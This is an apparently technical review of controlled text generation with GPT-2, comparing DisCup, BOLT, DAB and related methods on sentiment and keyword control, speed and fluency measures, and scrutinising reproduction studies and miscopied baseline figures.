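DisCup and BOLT also differ in how their outputs relate to the ideal target, p(x|a), which is a distribution over texts. DisCup at least samples from a definite distribution, that of GPT-2 with the prompt in front, restricted to the ten most probable next tokens. BOLT returns the lowest-energy text among a few drafts, and nobody has shown that its outputs follow any particular distribution. Greedy generation always gives the same draft for the same biases, so the variety among BOLT's texts must come from the random starting values and any noise in the updates. The BOLT paper doesn't mention such noise, but Pynadath and Zhang describe it as part of the method.

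Running BOLT for longer only gives it more chances to find a text with lower energy. This limitation matters little to someone who wants one pleasant sentence, but more to someone who needs a representative collection. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a method for producing such a collection. The method repeatedly proposes a change to a valid text and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the results approach the model's own distribution over valid texts if it runs long enough. The paper uses it to generate varied inputs for testing software, where a narrow set of inputs would miss faults.

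### How long a text takes

Liu and colleagues measured speed on the sentiment task with batches of 20 texts on an Nvidia RTX 8000 graphics card.

| Method | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- |
| BOLT | 13.79 |
| COLD | 2.04 |
| Mix and Match | 1.62 |
| MuCoLa | 0.80 |

BOLT was about 7 times as fast as COLD and 17 times as fast as MuCoLa because it makes fewer passes. COLD had a limit of 400 iterations, 50 times BOLT's eight. If COLD used all 400, each BOLT pass took about seven times as long as a COLD pass, which is expected because GPT-2 has to generate every BOLT draft one token at a time.

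BOLT's reported speed of 13.79 tokens per second probably counts the tokens of all 20 texts in a batch, in which case a batch of twenty-token texts would take 29 seconds. If the figure were for one text, twenty tokens would take 1.45 seconds. That seems too fast, because unsteered GPT-2 large needed 0.78 seconds for twenty tokens in Zhang and Song's test, and at that rate eight drafts would take over 6 seconds even without computing any gradients. The BOLT figure therefore probably doesn't show how long a user would wait for one text. It also isn't directly comparable with the 0.94 seconds that Zhang and Song reported for twenty tokens with DisCup, because the two papers used different hardware and batching.

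Lorandi and Belz ran both systems on the same model of graphics card, an RTX A6000, and measured 22.8 seconds per text for BOLT on sentiment, compared with half a second for DisCup. However, they let BOLT write up to 50 tokens and DisCup only 20. If both systems used their full length, BOLT took about 18 times as long per token. These figures exclude the time spent training DisCup's prompts, and without Zhang and Song's training times, we can't calculate how many texts DisCup must generate before it saves time overall.

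With keywords, BOLT took 288.7 seconds per text. Lorandi and Belz estimated that their full set of keyword experiments would take more than ten days, so they ran BOLT on only one of their four collections of openings. They don't report the number of drafts, but the keyword runs took 12.7 times as long as the sentiment runs, which is close to the 12.5-fold difference between eight drafts and the limit of 100. Most keyword runs therefore probably reached that limit.

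### Replacing small pushes with whole tokens

Pynadath and Zhang trace BOLT's difficulties to the mismatch between continuous biases and discrete tokens. Over a run of 50 drafts, the number of tokens that changed from one draft to the next fell, and BOLT tried only a few different tokens at each position. Perplexity also got worse. Running BOLT for longer therefore doesn't reliably improve the text, and stopping early is partly a way to keep it from getting worse.

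Their alternative, Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing or DAB, keeps the cycle of drafting and scoring but replaces the tuned vectors with a sequence of "bias tokens", one for each position. A bias token is a suggestion about meaning, and it doesn't have to appear in the text. One cycle has four steps:

1. GPT-2 writes a draft greedily, without biases the first time.
2. The program computes the gradient of the constraint score f with respect to the draft's own tokens. This gives an estimate, for every position and every possible token, of how much a swap would improve the score.
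3. At each position, the program draws a bias token at random, favouring tokens with high estimates.
4. The program lowers each token's logit according to how far its embedding lies from that of the bias token, and GPT-2 writes the next draft with these altered logits.

For step 3, the probability of drawing token j at position i is proportional to

exp( g_ij · (1 − b_ij) / τ )

where g_ij is the estimate and b_ij is 1 for the token already in the draft and 0 for all others. The temperature τ is 0.1, and only the 250 tokens that GPT-2 finds most probable at that position can be drawn. Suppose the draft contains "dry" and the estimates are 0.1 for "cooked" and 0.3 for "delicious". The current token always counts as zero, so the three weights are e^0, e^1 and e^3. If these are the only candidates, the program draws "delicious" 84% of the time, "cooked" 11% and "dry" 4%. BOLT might need several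 drafts to build up enough bias for the same change.

Step 4 chooses the next token as

y_i = argmax_j ( z_ij − w_i · r_i · ‖e(b_i) − e(j)‖² )

where z_ij is the model's logit for token j, e(j) is that token's embedding and b_i is the bias token. The factor r_i scales the vector of distances so that it has the same length as the vector of logits. The weight w_i falls along the text as in BOLT, from a starting value of about 1.05 for sentiment. The bias is therefore strong from the first cycle, whereas BOLT's begins near zero. Pynadath and Zhang checked whether the scaling alone explained the improvement by adding it to BOLT, but BOLT still changed far fewer tokens than DAB.

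DAB also needs much less computation for its gradient. BOLT's gradient goes back from the energy through the classifier and then through every step GPT-2 took to generate the draft, since each bias influenced all the later tokens. DAB's gradient stops at the draft. In a profile of both programs, BOLT's most computationally intensive operation ran 3,098 times in one gradient computation, while DAB's equivalent ran 74 times. DAB doesn't need the straight-through estimator either, although its estimates in step 2 still extrapolate the effect of a complete swap from that of a tiny one.

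Pynadath and Zhang report 23.2 tokens per second for DAB and 9.5 for BOLT. These figures count the tokens of every draft, including discarded ones, so they aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' 13.79. Pynadath and Zhang chose the number of drafts to make the total time roughly equal, so DAB's higher speed gives it more attempts, 20 for sentiment compared with BOLT's eight. At the reported speeds, a twenty-token text takes about 17 seconds with either method. In their tests, DAB controlled sentiment better than BOLT, with similar fluency.

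In theory, DAB samples from a joint distribution over texts and bias tokens, but in practice it too searches for one good text. It ignores the language model's part of the formula when drawing bias tokens, generates each text greedily instead of sampling it, and returns the draft with the best constraint score.

### Sharing the biases and choosing where to intervene

Later researchers have kept BOLT's idea of adding numbers just before the token is chosen, but have changed how long those numbers stay in use. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) stays closest to BOLT. It adds a separate vector at each position to the last internal vector before the output layer. Because that layer is linear, this has the same effect as BOLT's h^b. The paper also notes that neither method can, in general, reproduce the ideal steered distribution, which raises each text's probability according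 to its reward. The right correction at position 10 depends on the first nine tokens, but both methods apply the same vector there whatever those tokens are.

*SLOT* (2025) tunes a single vector for each prompt and uses it at every position of the answer, so the computation needed for tuning no longer grows with each new token. *Amortized Latent Steering* (2025) removes the tuning for each prompt. It computes one vector in advance by comparing a model's internal states in correct and incorrect answers to 1,500 mathematics problems, then uses that vector for every new question. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) also uses one fixed vector, which holds logit biases applied at every step of every text. The paper proves that this can be ideal only if each token needs the same correction relative to the others in all contexts. Sentiment easily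 violates that condition, since "good" should become more likely after "The food was" and less likely after "The food was not".

Other successors keep the search but replace the small classifier with a reward model, a large network that scores answers for qualities such as helpfulness or safety. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) revises a frozen model's output block by block, accepting or rejecting each change based partly on its reward score. It reports better results than ordinary generation across five models and six benchmarks.

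Yuan and colleagues returned to COLD's approach of adjusting the logits of a whole answer at once, starting from an answer the model had written. They argue that this lets a model recover from a harmful opening, because later words can influence earlier ones. But Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, found that the method often produced incoherent text. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an AI judge gave the steered answers an average helpfulness score of 7.34, compared with 8.03 for the unsteered model's answers. This supports Liu and colleagues' decision to have the model write every draft from left to right.

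Lin and Zhang's method builds on DAB but intervenes only where the language model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities. When the entropy rises above a threshold, the method uses the reward model's gradient to choose a token, inserts it and lets the language model continue to the next uncertain point. It generates several versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. At a threshold of 1.5, the inserted tokens made up about 10% of the text.

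They also dropped DAB's random draw and always took the token with the highest estimate, because the gradients of a large reward model are noisy. On a set of science questions, accuracy was 95% with this rule and 89% with random draws. The best way to use a gradient may depend on how reliable it is, so a result from a small sentiment classifier may not carry over to a large reward model.

Lin and Zhang's method is still slow. It took 252 minutes to produce 100 answers of at most 150 tokens, or about two and a half minutes each. Generating 64 candidates for each answer and keeping the one with the highest reward took 201 minutes. On the science questions, where answers were longer, Lin and Zhang's method was faster, taking 274 minutes compared with 1,092.

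## How reliably do DisCup and BOLT control sentiment?

Sentiment is a main test in both the DisCup and BOLT papers, and the only attribute on which anyone has since run the two systems side by side. A system whose output didn't depend on the request would produce the requested sentiment 50% of the time. In the original tests, DisCup produced it in 94% of texts with neutral openings, and BOLT in 80% of its texts. When Lorandi and Belz reran both systems, DisCup scored 92% on the same openings, but BOLT scored only 65% on openings like those in its original test.

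### DisCup with neutral and opposite openings

Zhang and Song tested DisCup on 10,000 openings that Liu and colleagues had selected for their work on DExperts. Liu's team took 100,000 openings from web pages, generated 25 continuations of each with GPT-2 large, and used a classifier to label the sentiment of each continuation. They kept 5,000 neutral openings (12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25), 2,500 negative openings (no positive continuations) and 2,500 positive openings (at least 24). The neutral openings test whether a system can steer a balanced text towards a chosen sentiment. The positive and negative openings test opposite-prompt steering, in which the system is asked for the sentiment opposite to the one the opening leans towards.

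The table gives the share of 20-token texts with the requested sentiment.

| System | Positive text, neutral opening | Positive text, negative opening | Negative text, neutral opening | Negative text, positive opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered GPT-2 large | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| Plain prompt tuning | 78.1% | 40.9% | 73.2% | 49.3% |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 96.2% | 64.0% |
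| DisCup without unlikelihood | 91.6% | 49.9% | 90.6% | 60.8% |
| DisCup | 95.0% | 65.0% | 93.6% | 68.8% |

The unsteered figures result from how the team selected openings. The 0.0% figure is there because the team kept only openings with no positive continuations. Fresh continuations of the same openings would probably include a few positive ones.

With neutral openings, DisCup and DExperts are about equal. DisCup leads by half a point for positive text and trails by 2.6 points for negative text. DisCup does better when the opening has the opposite sentiment to the target. It turned 65% of the negative openings positive, compared with 36% for DExperts, but led by only 5 points when turning positive openings negative.

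Plain prompt tuning also beat DExperts at turning negative openings positive, though it did much worse with neutral ones. The film words are a likely reason, since a text that turns into a film review also drops the bad news it began with. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model they fine-tuned on positive reviews and used on its own. It scored 80% with neutral openings and 44% with negative ones, and it tended to steer every text towards films. Only about 3% of DisCup's texts contained film words, so turning texts into film reviews can't explain its 65% score.

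The unlikelihood penalty raised perplexity from 44 to 49 for positive text and from 37 to 46 for negative text. It also improved control by about 3 points with neutral openings and 8 to 15 points with opposite ones, which is too much to come from chance in sampling. All of DisCup's percentages correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 5,000 or 2,500, so Zhang and Song probably generated one continuation per opening. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, would then be about 0.3 points for neutral openings and 1 point for opposite ones. However, they report no repeated training runs, and a second run might have changed the results by more than the standard error.

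Keeping the best of six versions of each prompt can't have inflated the scores by much. If all six were equally good, picking the highest-scoring one would add about 0.4 points with neutral openings and 1.2 with openings of the opposite sentiment. Choosing the other settings on the same openings could add a little more, but not enough to explain the lead over plain prompt tuning.

The DisCup paper takes its results for DExperts and several other baselines from the DExperts team's published files instead of rerunning those systems. It seems to have swapped two figures in the process. Its table gives CTRL 77.2% for positive text with neutral openings, but in the DExperts paper that is the score of a GPT-2 model retrained on positive web pages, and CTRL scores 61.8%. Neither figure is close enough to DisCup's to affect the comparison.

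In the small human test, the five raters also scored how well each system's 20 texts expressed the requested sentiment. DisCup averaged 7.8 out of 10, DExperts 5.8, plain prompt tuning 5.3 and CTRL 4.7. The gap between DisCup and DExperts is surprisingly wide, given that the classifier rates the two about equally with neutral openings. According to the paper's appendix, the raters saw no opposite-prompt steering. Requests for positive text used only neutral and positive openings, and requests for negative text used only neutral and negative ones. The test supports DisCup's first place, but with so few texts and no figure for how well the raters agreed, it gives little evidence of the size of its lead.

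### BOLT according to two classifiers and human raters

In the BOLT paper, Liu and colleagues used 15 short openings such as "The chicken" and "The lake". For each opening, every system generated 20 texts per sentiment at each of three lengths (12, 20 and 50 tokens), for a total of 1,800 texts per system. They then measured control in three ways.

| System | Classifier used for steering | Second classifier | Human raters |
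| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COLD | 61.5% | 55.1% | – |
| MuCoLa | 93.2% | 86.6% | 65.0% |
| Mix and Match | 96.1% | 85.0% | 33.9% |
| BOLT | 95.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% |

BOLT's score falls by 16 points when a different classifier measures sentiment, the largest drop of the four. Some drop is expected because BOLT returns the draft with the lowest energy, which favours drafts whose sentiment its own classifier overrates. The second classifier isn't fully independent, since both were trained on Yelp reviews.

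The human figure, 56.7%, is lower still, but the raters could answer "neutral", while the classifiers had to label every text positive or negative. A neutral sentence about a lake would fail with the raters but have an even chance of passing a classifier, so the 50% baseline doesn't apply to the human figure. The team doesn't report how many of the remaining texts were neutral and how many had the opposite sentiment.

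Two people labelled each text and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are consistent with 90 texts per system, which would give a standard error of about 5 points. BOLT scored 8 points lower than MuCoLa, but the difference could therefore be due to chance.

Both classifiers found the requested sentiment in at least 85% of Mix and Match's texts, but the raters found it in only 34%. One of its printed "positive" texts is a fragment about a book of prophets that reads like an entry in a library catalogue. A classifier can label such a text positive even if a reader would notice no feeling in it, so a high classifier score is weaker evidence when the text is barely readable. BOLT's texts are much more fluent, and the raters chose them as the most fluent of three in 74% of comparisons.

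### Twelve systems on the same openings

Lorandi and Belz wanted to compare such systems using the same openings and classifiers, which differ across the original papers. They searched a large archive of language-technology papers in September 2023 and found 110 that proposed a new method for controlled text generation. Of these, 44 dealt with sentiment, topic or keywords, and only 10 came with both code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the rest, then added two widely used baselines and two instructed language models. That made twelve systems, nine of which can control sentiment.

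The evaluation used four sets of openings: 35 short ones from the PPLM paper, the 5,000 neutral web openings from the DExperts test, 1,571 from a collection of short stories, and 625 image captions and similar sentences. Each system generated a positive and a negative text for every opening with each of three random seeds, or about 43,000 texts per system. The overall scores weight each set by its size, so the neutral web openings account for 69% of the weight and the short PPLM openings for 0.5%.

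Three off-the-shelf classifiers then classified the texts by sentiment. DistilBERT and T5 were trained on SST-2, a two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank's film reviews, and DeBERTa was trained on Yelp reviews. The table omits the two instructed models, whose scores fell between the highest and lowest shown.

| System | DistilBERT (films) | T5 (films) | DeBERTa (Yelp) | Average | Seconds per text |
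| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior CTG | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% | 0.35 |
| DisCup | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.5% | 0.50 |
| GeDi | 95.0% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 91.2% | 2.84 |
| PPLM | 74.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.8% | 37.42 |
| BOLT | 65.0% | 62.6% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 22.80 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2% | 60.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% | 14.69 |
| DExperts | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50.4% | 0.19 |

Prior CTG trains prefixes through a compressed representation of texts, and CAT-PAW varies the strength of the steering from one position to the next.

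DisCup comes second, about a point behind Prior CTG, and that gap is well within the spread of DisCup's own results. BOLT is much slower and much less effective at controlling sentiment, but it takes up less storage (3.7 gigabytes compared with 5.0) because it needs only GPT-2 large and a small classifier.

A system that ignores the requested sentiment has a baseline score of 50%, whatever the openings are like. If a classifier calls a share p of its texts positive, the system succeeds on p of the positive requests and 1 − p of the negative ones, which average to one half. BOLT's 63.6% is the score one would get if 27% of its texts followed the request and the rest ignored it. For DisCup, the corresponding share is 83%.

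Lorandi and Belz did not compare the systems under fully equal conditions. They kept the length settings they had adopted for each system, so DisCup and DExperts generated up to 20 tokens, BOLT and PPLM up to 50, and GeDi up to 100. The underlying models also ranged from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 XL. Lorandi and Belz ran no tests of statistical significance. They also used no human raters, which they name as a limitation because automatic measures may miss whether a text is coherent or appropriate.

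Using several classifiers was worthwhile because GeDi's rank depends on the classifier. It ranks first with DistilBERT and T5 but third with DeBERTa. Taking a majority vote instead of an average also moves GeDi from third to first, because DeBERTa's labels differ most often from those of the other two. The scores for DisCup and BOLT barely change, at 92.9% and 62.9%.

### The DExperts result looks like a failed run

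For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their scores with published ones on the same sets of openings. These are the sentiment results.

| System | Openings | Published | Re-run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior CTG | PPLM | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| BOLT | PPLM | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM | PPLM | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW | PPLM | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| DExperts | Neutral web | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup | Neutral web | 94.3% | 92.2% |

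The fall for DExperts is by far the largest, and it is probably a mistake in the re-run. DExperts computes its logits as

z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. Liu and colleagues set α to 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. Lorandi and Belz list α as 0.0 in their appendix. With that value the second term vanishes and only unsteered GPT-2 large remains.

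The scores fit the explanation that steering was off. All three classifiers put DExperts within half a point of 50%, the score expected if the requested sentiment had no effect on the output. Even weak steering would normally shift the score by a point or two in a sample of this size. This explanation is an inference from the listed setting and the scores. Lorandi and Belz don't discuss it, and treat the result as a genuine gap between the published performance and their own.

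This matters for their broader conclusion that published figures may substantially misrepresent what systems can do. Their comparison has eight pairs of scores, the six in the table and two for topic control. The re-run score was lower in five pairs and higher in three. The correlation between published and re-run scores was only 0.31, but it rises to 0.74 without the DExperts pair. Seven pairs are too few for firm conclusions, but a single suspect run accounts for much of the apparent disagreement.

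BOLT's results also warrant caution. Lorandi and Belz treated each system's code as a black box and aimed to use the original settings. If one wrong setting went unnoticed in DExperts, a less obvious one could have weakened BOLT.

### What could explain BOLT's lower score?

The original tests may have overstated how well DisCup and BOLT control sentiment, because the classifier that scored the outputs was trained on data from the same source as the classifier that steered them. DisCup's discriminator was trained on SST-5, the five-grade version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and Zhang and Song evaluated the results with a classifier trained on SST-2, which comes from the same film reviews. BOLT's two classifiers were both trained on Yelp data. Classifiers with the same training data may make the same mistakes, and a steering method could learn to exploit them.

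Shared training data seems to have had little effect on DisCup's score. In the re-run, the score was about 3.6 points lower with the Yelp classifier than with the two film-review classifiers, and the Yelp classifier's own errors may explain part of this gap. When Lorandi and Belz tested it on real Yelp reviews, it missed 27% of the positive ones, though it almost never labelled a negative review positive. GeDi, whose sentiment model was also trained on film reviews, fell by 14 to 17 points, so shared training data may have helped it more.

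Shared training data can't explain BOLT's drop from 80%, because BOLT scored about as low with the Yelp classifier (63.2%) as with the two film-review classifiers (62.6% and 65.0%). If shared training data were the cause, the score should have dropped only with the film-review classifiers.

Text length isn't a convincing explanation either. BOLT's comparison of schedules for the biases also used 50-token texts, and the standard schedule gave 79.7% control.

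Nor do the openings explain much. On the 35 PPLM openings, BOLT scored 64.9%, hardly better than its overall average. That figure rests on only 210 texts, so its standard error is about 3 points, but the gap to the published 80.1% is 15. (The team's original 15 openings also came from the PPLM paper, so the two sets should be similar.)

Pynadath and Zhang also tested BOLT, as a baseline for their own method, DAB. They used the PPLM openings and the same three text lengths as the BOLT team, and asked only for positive text. They report the average probability that a classifier assigns to positive sentiment, not the share of positive texts.

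| System | Classifier used for steering | Yelp classifier | SST-2 classifier | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COLD | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 15.9 |
| MuCoLa | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 34.8 |
| BOLT | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 9.9 |
| DAB | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 11.8 |

These results are much closer to BOLT's original results than to those of Lorandi and Belz. They also count against the idea that shared training data inflates BOLT's score, because BOLT scored lower on the Yelp classifier than on the other outside classifier. DAB did better than BOLT on all three classifiers, but its perplexity was slightly higher.

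The two re-runs don't strictly contradict each other. A system that always wrote cheerful text would do well in Pynadath and Zhang's test but score 50% in Lorandi and Belz's, so only the second test would reveal a weakness at writing negative text. Unsteered text may also lean positive with openings like these, which would make an average probability of 0.75 less impressive than it seems. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium continued their 15 openings positively 56% of the time.

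The remaining possible explanation is a difference in settings. Lorandi and Belz used the published learning rate of 0.025, but they list an option called "init from vocabulary" as switched on. Liu and colleagues describe starting the biases from random values close to zero and mention no such option. Lorandi and Belz don't list the number of drafts or the weight of the fluency term.

Judging by its running time, BOLT probably wrote and revised its drafts as intended, but the revisions changed the sentiment less often than in the original test. At the speed Zhang and Song measured for unsteered GPT-2 large on the same kind of graphics card, eight drafts of 50 tokens would take about 16 seconds. BOLT took 22.8 seconds per text, and the remaining 7 seconds or so is a plausible amount of time for computing gradients. Running the released code on the original 15 openings and judging the texts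 with both sets of classifiers could help explain why the results differ.

### Perplexity and SLOR

BOLT had the lowest perplexity in the re-run, at 17.0, compared with 117.5 for DisCup. This is consistent with BOLT barely steering its texts, since a model similar to GPT-2 would assign high probability to text that GPT-2 would have written anyway. But low perplexity alone doesn't show weak steering, because in the original BOLT test, BOLT had both lower perplexity than COLD (8.1 compared with 9.1) and better control (80% compared with 55%).

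Perplexity here depends more on how a system picks its tokens than on how strongly it steers. BOLT decodes greedily, which keeps perplexity low whether or not its biases have much effect. DExperts picks tokens at random, and its perplexity in the re-run was 64.9, nearly four times BOLT's, even though it was probably not steering at all.

DisCup's perplexity in the re-run is more than twice the 46 to 49 that Zhang and Song reported. Lorandi and Belz list a "ranking scope" of 50, which may mean that they sampled from the top 50 tokens instead of the top ten. That would explain much of the increase, and also the 2-point fall in control, since perplexity rose and control fell when Zhang and Song tested the same change. The rest of the rise in perplexity may come from the scoring models. Lorandi and Belz averaged the results of GPT-2 XL and BLOOM, a model from a different family, while Zhang and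 Song used GPT-2 large, the same model that had generated the texts.

Perplexity has a more general weakness, which is that it penalises rare words even when they are the right ones. Lorandi and Belz therefore prefer SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio. For a text S with |S| tokens, it is

SLOR(S) = (1/|S|) · [ ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S) ]

where p_M(S) is the probability that the scoring model gives to the text, and p_u(S) is the product of the probabilities that its tokens have without any context. Higher values are better. Suppose a model gives "penicillin" a probability of 2% in a sentence about an infection, and the word's probability without context is 0.001%. The context has made the word 2,000 times as likely, which contributes ln 2,000 = 7.6 to the sum. If "the" has a probability of 10% in some sentence and 5% without context, it contributes only ln 2 = 0.7. Perplexity favours "the" because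 10% is more than 2%, while SLOR favours "penicillin".

For the systems designed for controlled generation, this correction makes almost no difference.

| System | Perplexity (lower is better) | SLOR (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BOLT | 17.0 | 13.2 |
| PPLM | 29.9 | 12.9 |
| DExperts | 64.9 | 11.9 |
| Prior CTG | 74.6 | 12.0 |
| GeDi | 98.9 | 11.6 |
| DisCup | 117.5 | 11.4 |
| CAT-PAW | 128.8 | 10.7 |

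Only DExperts and Prior CTG swap places between the perplexity and SLOR rankings, and the correlation between the two measures is −0.98. The correlation weakens to −0.07 when Lorandi and Belz include the instructed models. One of these models, Falcon 40B Instruct, had an average perplexity of 1,911 when given only a short instruction, but an ordinary SLOR of 12.7.

Lorandi and Belz attribute this to SLOR's correction for rare words, but that can't be the whole explanation. For the correction alone to reconcile the two measures, Falcon's words would have to be about 60 times as rare as BOLT's on average, which is hard to believe of ordinary prose.

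A simpler reason is that perplexity is an exponential, so a few bizarre texts can dominate the average. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 200,000, the mean is about 2,020. SLOR uses logarithms, and averaging the logarithms of those hundred perplexities, then converting back, gives about 22. Liu and colleagues noticed this problem in the DExperts experiments, where PPLM's poor average perplexity came from occasional texts with extremely high values. Reporting the median perplexity would help distinguish a system that usually produces clumsy text from one that occasionally produces bizarre text.

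The SLOR values are also puzzling. Together, BOLT's perplexity and SLOR imply that its average token has a probability of about one in nine million without context, far below the one in 50,257 it would have if all tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary were equally likely. Lorandi and Belz took these context-free probabilities from the scoring models, not from word counts, and the models may give strange results without context. Their SLOR scores may therefore correct for something other than how rare a word is.

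BOLT ranks first on both measures, but this doesn't show whether its texts read better than DisCup's, because the comparison is between greedy text and sampled text. People have not rated the two systems' texts together in any study.

### What the re-run leaves open about DisCup

DisCup's result held up well in the re-run, but this was a less demanding test for DisCup than for BOLT. Lorandi and Belz reused Zhang and Song's trained prompts, their neutral openings for most of the texts, and their DistilBERT classifier as one of three judges. The study confirms that these two prompts work, including with other kinds of openings and when judged by a classifier trained on different reviews. It doesn't show that new prompts trained with DisCup's loss would work as well.

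Lorandi and Belz also left out the 5,000 prompts that lean towards one sentiment, so they didn't repeat the test of steering text towards the sentiment opposite to the prompt's. BOLT has no published result on this test, because neither its own team nor Pynadath and Zhang used prompts chosen to lean against the target sentiment.

At first sight, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, fill the gap for DisCup. They present results for it on neutral and opposite openings as a baseline for TOLE, their own method. TOLE also trains a short prompt for GPT-2 large with the help of a classifier, but it learns from texts that the model has written. Each token's reward depends on how much that token changed the classifier's estimate:

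r = σ( p(a | text with the token) − p(a | text before it) )

where a is the requested sentiment and σ is a function that squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. A cheerful word in an already cheerful text therefore earns little extra reward. Li and colleagues also add noise to the rewards, so that the prompt is less likely to learn the classifier's quirks.

Li and colleagues took their DisCup figures from Zhang and Song's results and seem to have copied the wrong rows, which makes TOLE's advantage look larger than it is. All four control scores match, to the second decimal, those that Zhang and Song reported for DisCup *without* the unlikelihood loss. The perplexity of 40.46 is exactly the average of the two values for that version.

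| Opposite-prompt steering | DisCup as Li and colleagues list it | Full DisCup | TOLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive text, negative opening | 49.9% | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| Negative text, positive opening | 60.8% | 68.8% | 72.8% |

TOLE's lead shrinks from 19 points to 4 in one direction and from 12 to 4 in the other. Li and colleagues also trained two reinforcement-learning baselines that reward whole texts and change all the model's weights. These turned 43% and 47% of negative openings positive, well below the 65% reported for full DisCup. They turned 68% and 71% of positive openings negative, about the same as DisCup. If Zhang and Song's figures are right, a prompt of about ten vectors can match or beat retraining the whole model on this task. But their test is the only source of figures for opposite-prompt steering with full DisCup.

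## How reliably can BOLT put required keywords into a text?

BOLT nearly always gets at least one word from a short list into a text, but getting all of them in is much harder. When Lorandi and Belz re-ran BOLT, it included all four required words in about a quarter of its texts, and perplexity was very high. All the evidence on keywords concerns BOLT, since Zhang and Song tested DisCup only on sentiment and toxicity, and Lorandi and Belz list DisCup as a system for sentiment alone.

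### A word is either there or it isn't

A text can be slightly or strongly positive, so a classifier's estimate can show whether a search is getting closer to the desired sentiment. A required word is a hard constraint, so a draft about computer networks that lacks the word "server" fails as completely as one on an unrelated topic. An energy that recorded only success or failure would be the same for nearly every draft, and its gradient would be zero.

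Liu and colleagues therefore use differentiable BLEU. BLEU comes from machine translation and counts how many words or word sequences in a text also occur in a reference text. Here the reference is just the list of keywords, and only single words count. The differentiable version replaces the yes-or-no question of whether keyword w stands at position t with a number v_t(w) between 0 and 1. It slides each keyword along the text and combines the matches at all positions. Leaving out the details, the score for one keyword is

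match(w) = Σ_t v_t(w)

BOLT's drafts consist of whole tokens, so v_t(w) is 1 at the keyword's position and 0 everywhere else, and the score still jumps when a keyword appears. But the score's slope is never zero, because slightly increasing v_t("server") at any position would raise the sum. The straight-through estimator passes this slope to the biases, so the bias towards "server" grows at every position until the word outscores GPT-2's own choice at one of them.

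BOLT can need many drafts to put a required keyword into a text. A keyword has no substitutes, whereas a positive text can use "great", "lovely" or dozens of other words, some of which GPT-2 was already close to choosing. After an opening such as "The potato", the keyword's logit may be far below the highest one. Once one keyword is in the text, related ones may follow more easily, since "Linux" makes "server" more probable. Liu and colleagues print three keyword texts by BOLT, and two of them contain both of these words.

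Some keywords also span several tokens, which complicates scoring. GPT-2 splits "snowing" into two, for example. If the score counts tokens one at a time, as the paper's description suggests, it doesn't measure whether the two are adjacent and in the right order.

### One keyword or all of them

Liu and colleagues' first keyword test used seven topics with four keywords each. The keywords for computers were "router", "Linux", "keyboard" and "server". Each system wrote 2,100 texts of 20 tokens, with 20 texts for every combination of topic and opening. A text counted as a success if it contained at least one of its topic's four keywords.

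BOLT, COLD and MuCoLa all scored 100% for keyword inclusion, but each stopped searching as soon as one keyword appeared. The scores therefore show little more than that each program found one keyword before running out of attempts. Perplexity separates the systems better, at 8.9 for BOLT, 15.9 for COLD and 125.0 for MuCoLa.

The second, harder test used CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for one sentence containing every word in a given set, such as "car", "snow" and "drive". The 1,498 sets have 4.5 words on average. BOLT now had up to 100 drafts to include all the words in a set.

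| System | Keywords covered | Perplexity | Repeated three-word sequences per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COLD | 94.7% | 18.6 | 0.214 |
| MuCoLa | 99.8% | 25.9 | 0.022 |
| BOLT | 99.2% | 34.6 | 0.000 |

The coverage figures measure the share of required keywords that appear, not the share of texts that contain all of them. Each keyword set has at most five words, so a text that misses one loses at least a fifth of its coverage. At most about 4% of BOLT's texts can therefore have missed a keyword.

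Even so, Liu and colleagues list control with more than three keywords as a weakness of BOLT. Including all the keywords often took many more drafts than the other tasks did, and the long optimisation disrupted the text that GPT-2 would otherwise have written. BOLT had the lowest perplexity of the three systems when only one keyword had to appear and the highest when all of them did.

### All four keywords in the re-run

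Lorandi and Belz used the same seven lists of four keywords but counted success in several ways. Because BOLT is slow with keywords, they ran it only on the 35 short openings from the PPLM paper. With seven lists and three random seeds, that makes 735 texts. They also tested C BART, a model trained specifically to write sentences around given words, and two instructed models. The table gives the instructed models' results when the prompt contained no examples.

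| System | At least one keyword | All four | Coverage | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C BART | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 694 | 0.05 |
| BOLT | 99.0% | 26.7% | 64.7% | 1,298 | 288.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 89.8% | 27.6% | 57.9% | 455 | 2.0 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 63.6% | 28.8% | 46.1% | 7,487 | 1.5 |

Coverage is the share of required keywords that appear in the text, counting inflected forms such as "servers". C BART's true coverage is probably 100%, since Lorandi and Belz attribute the shortfall to the software that reduces words to their base forms.

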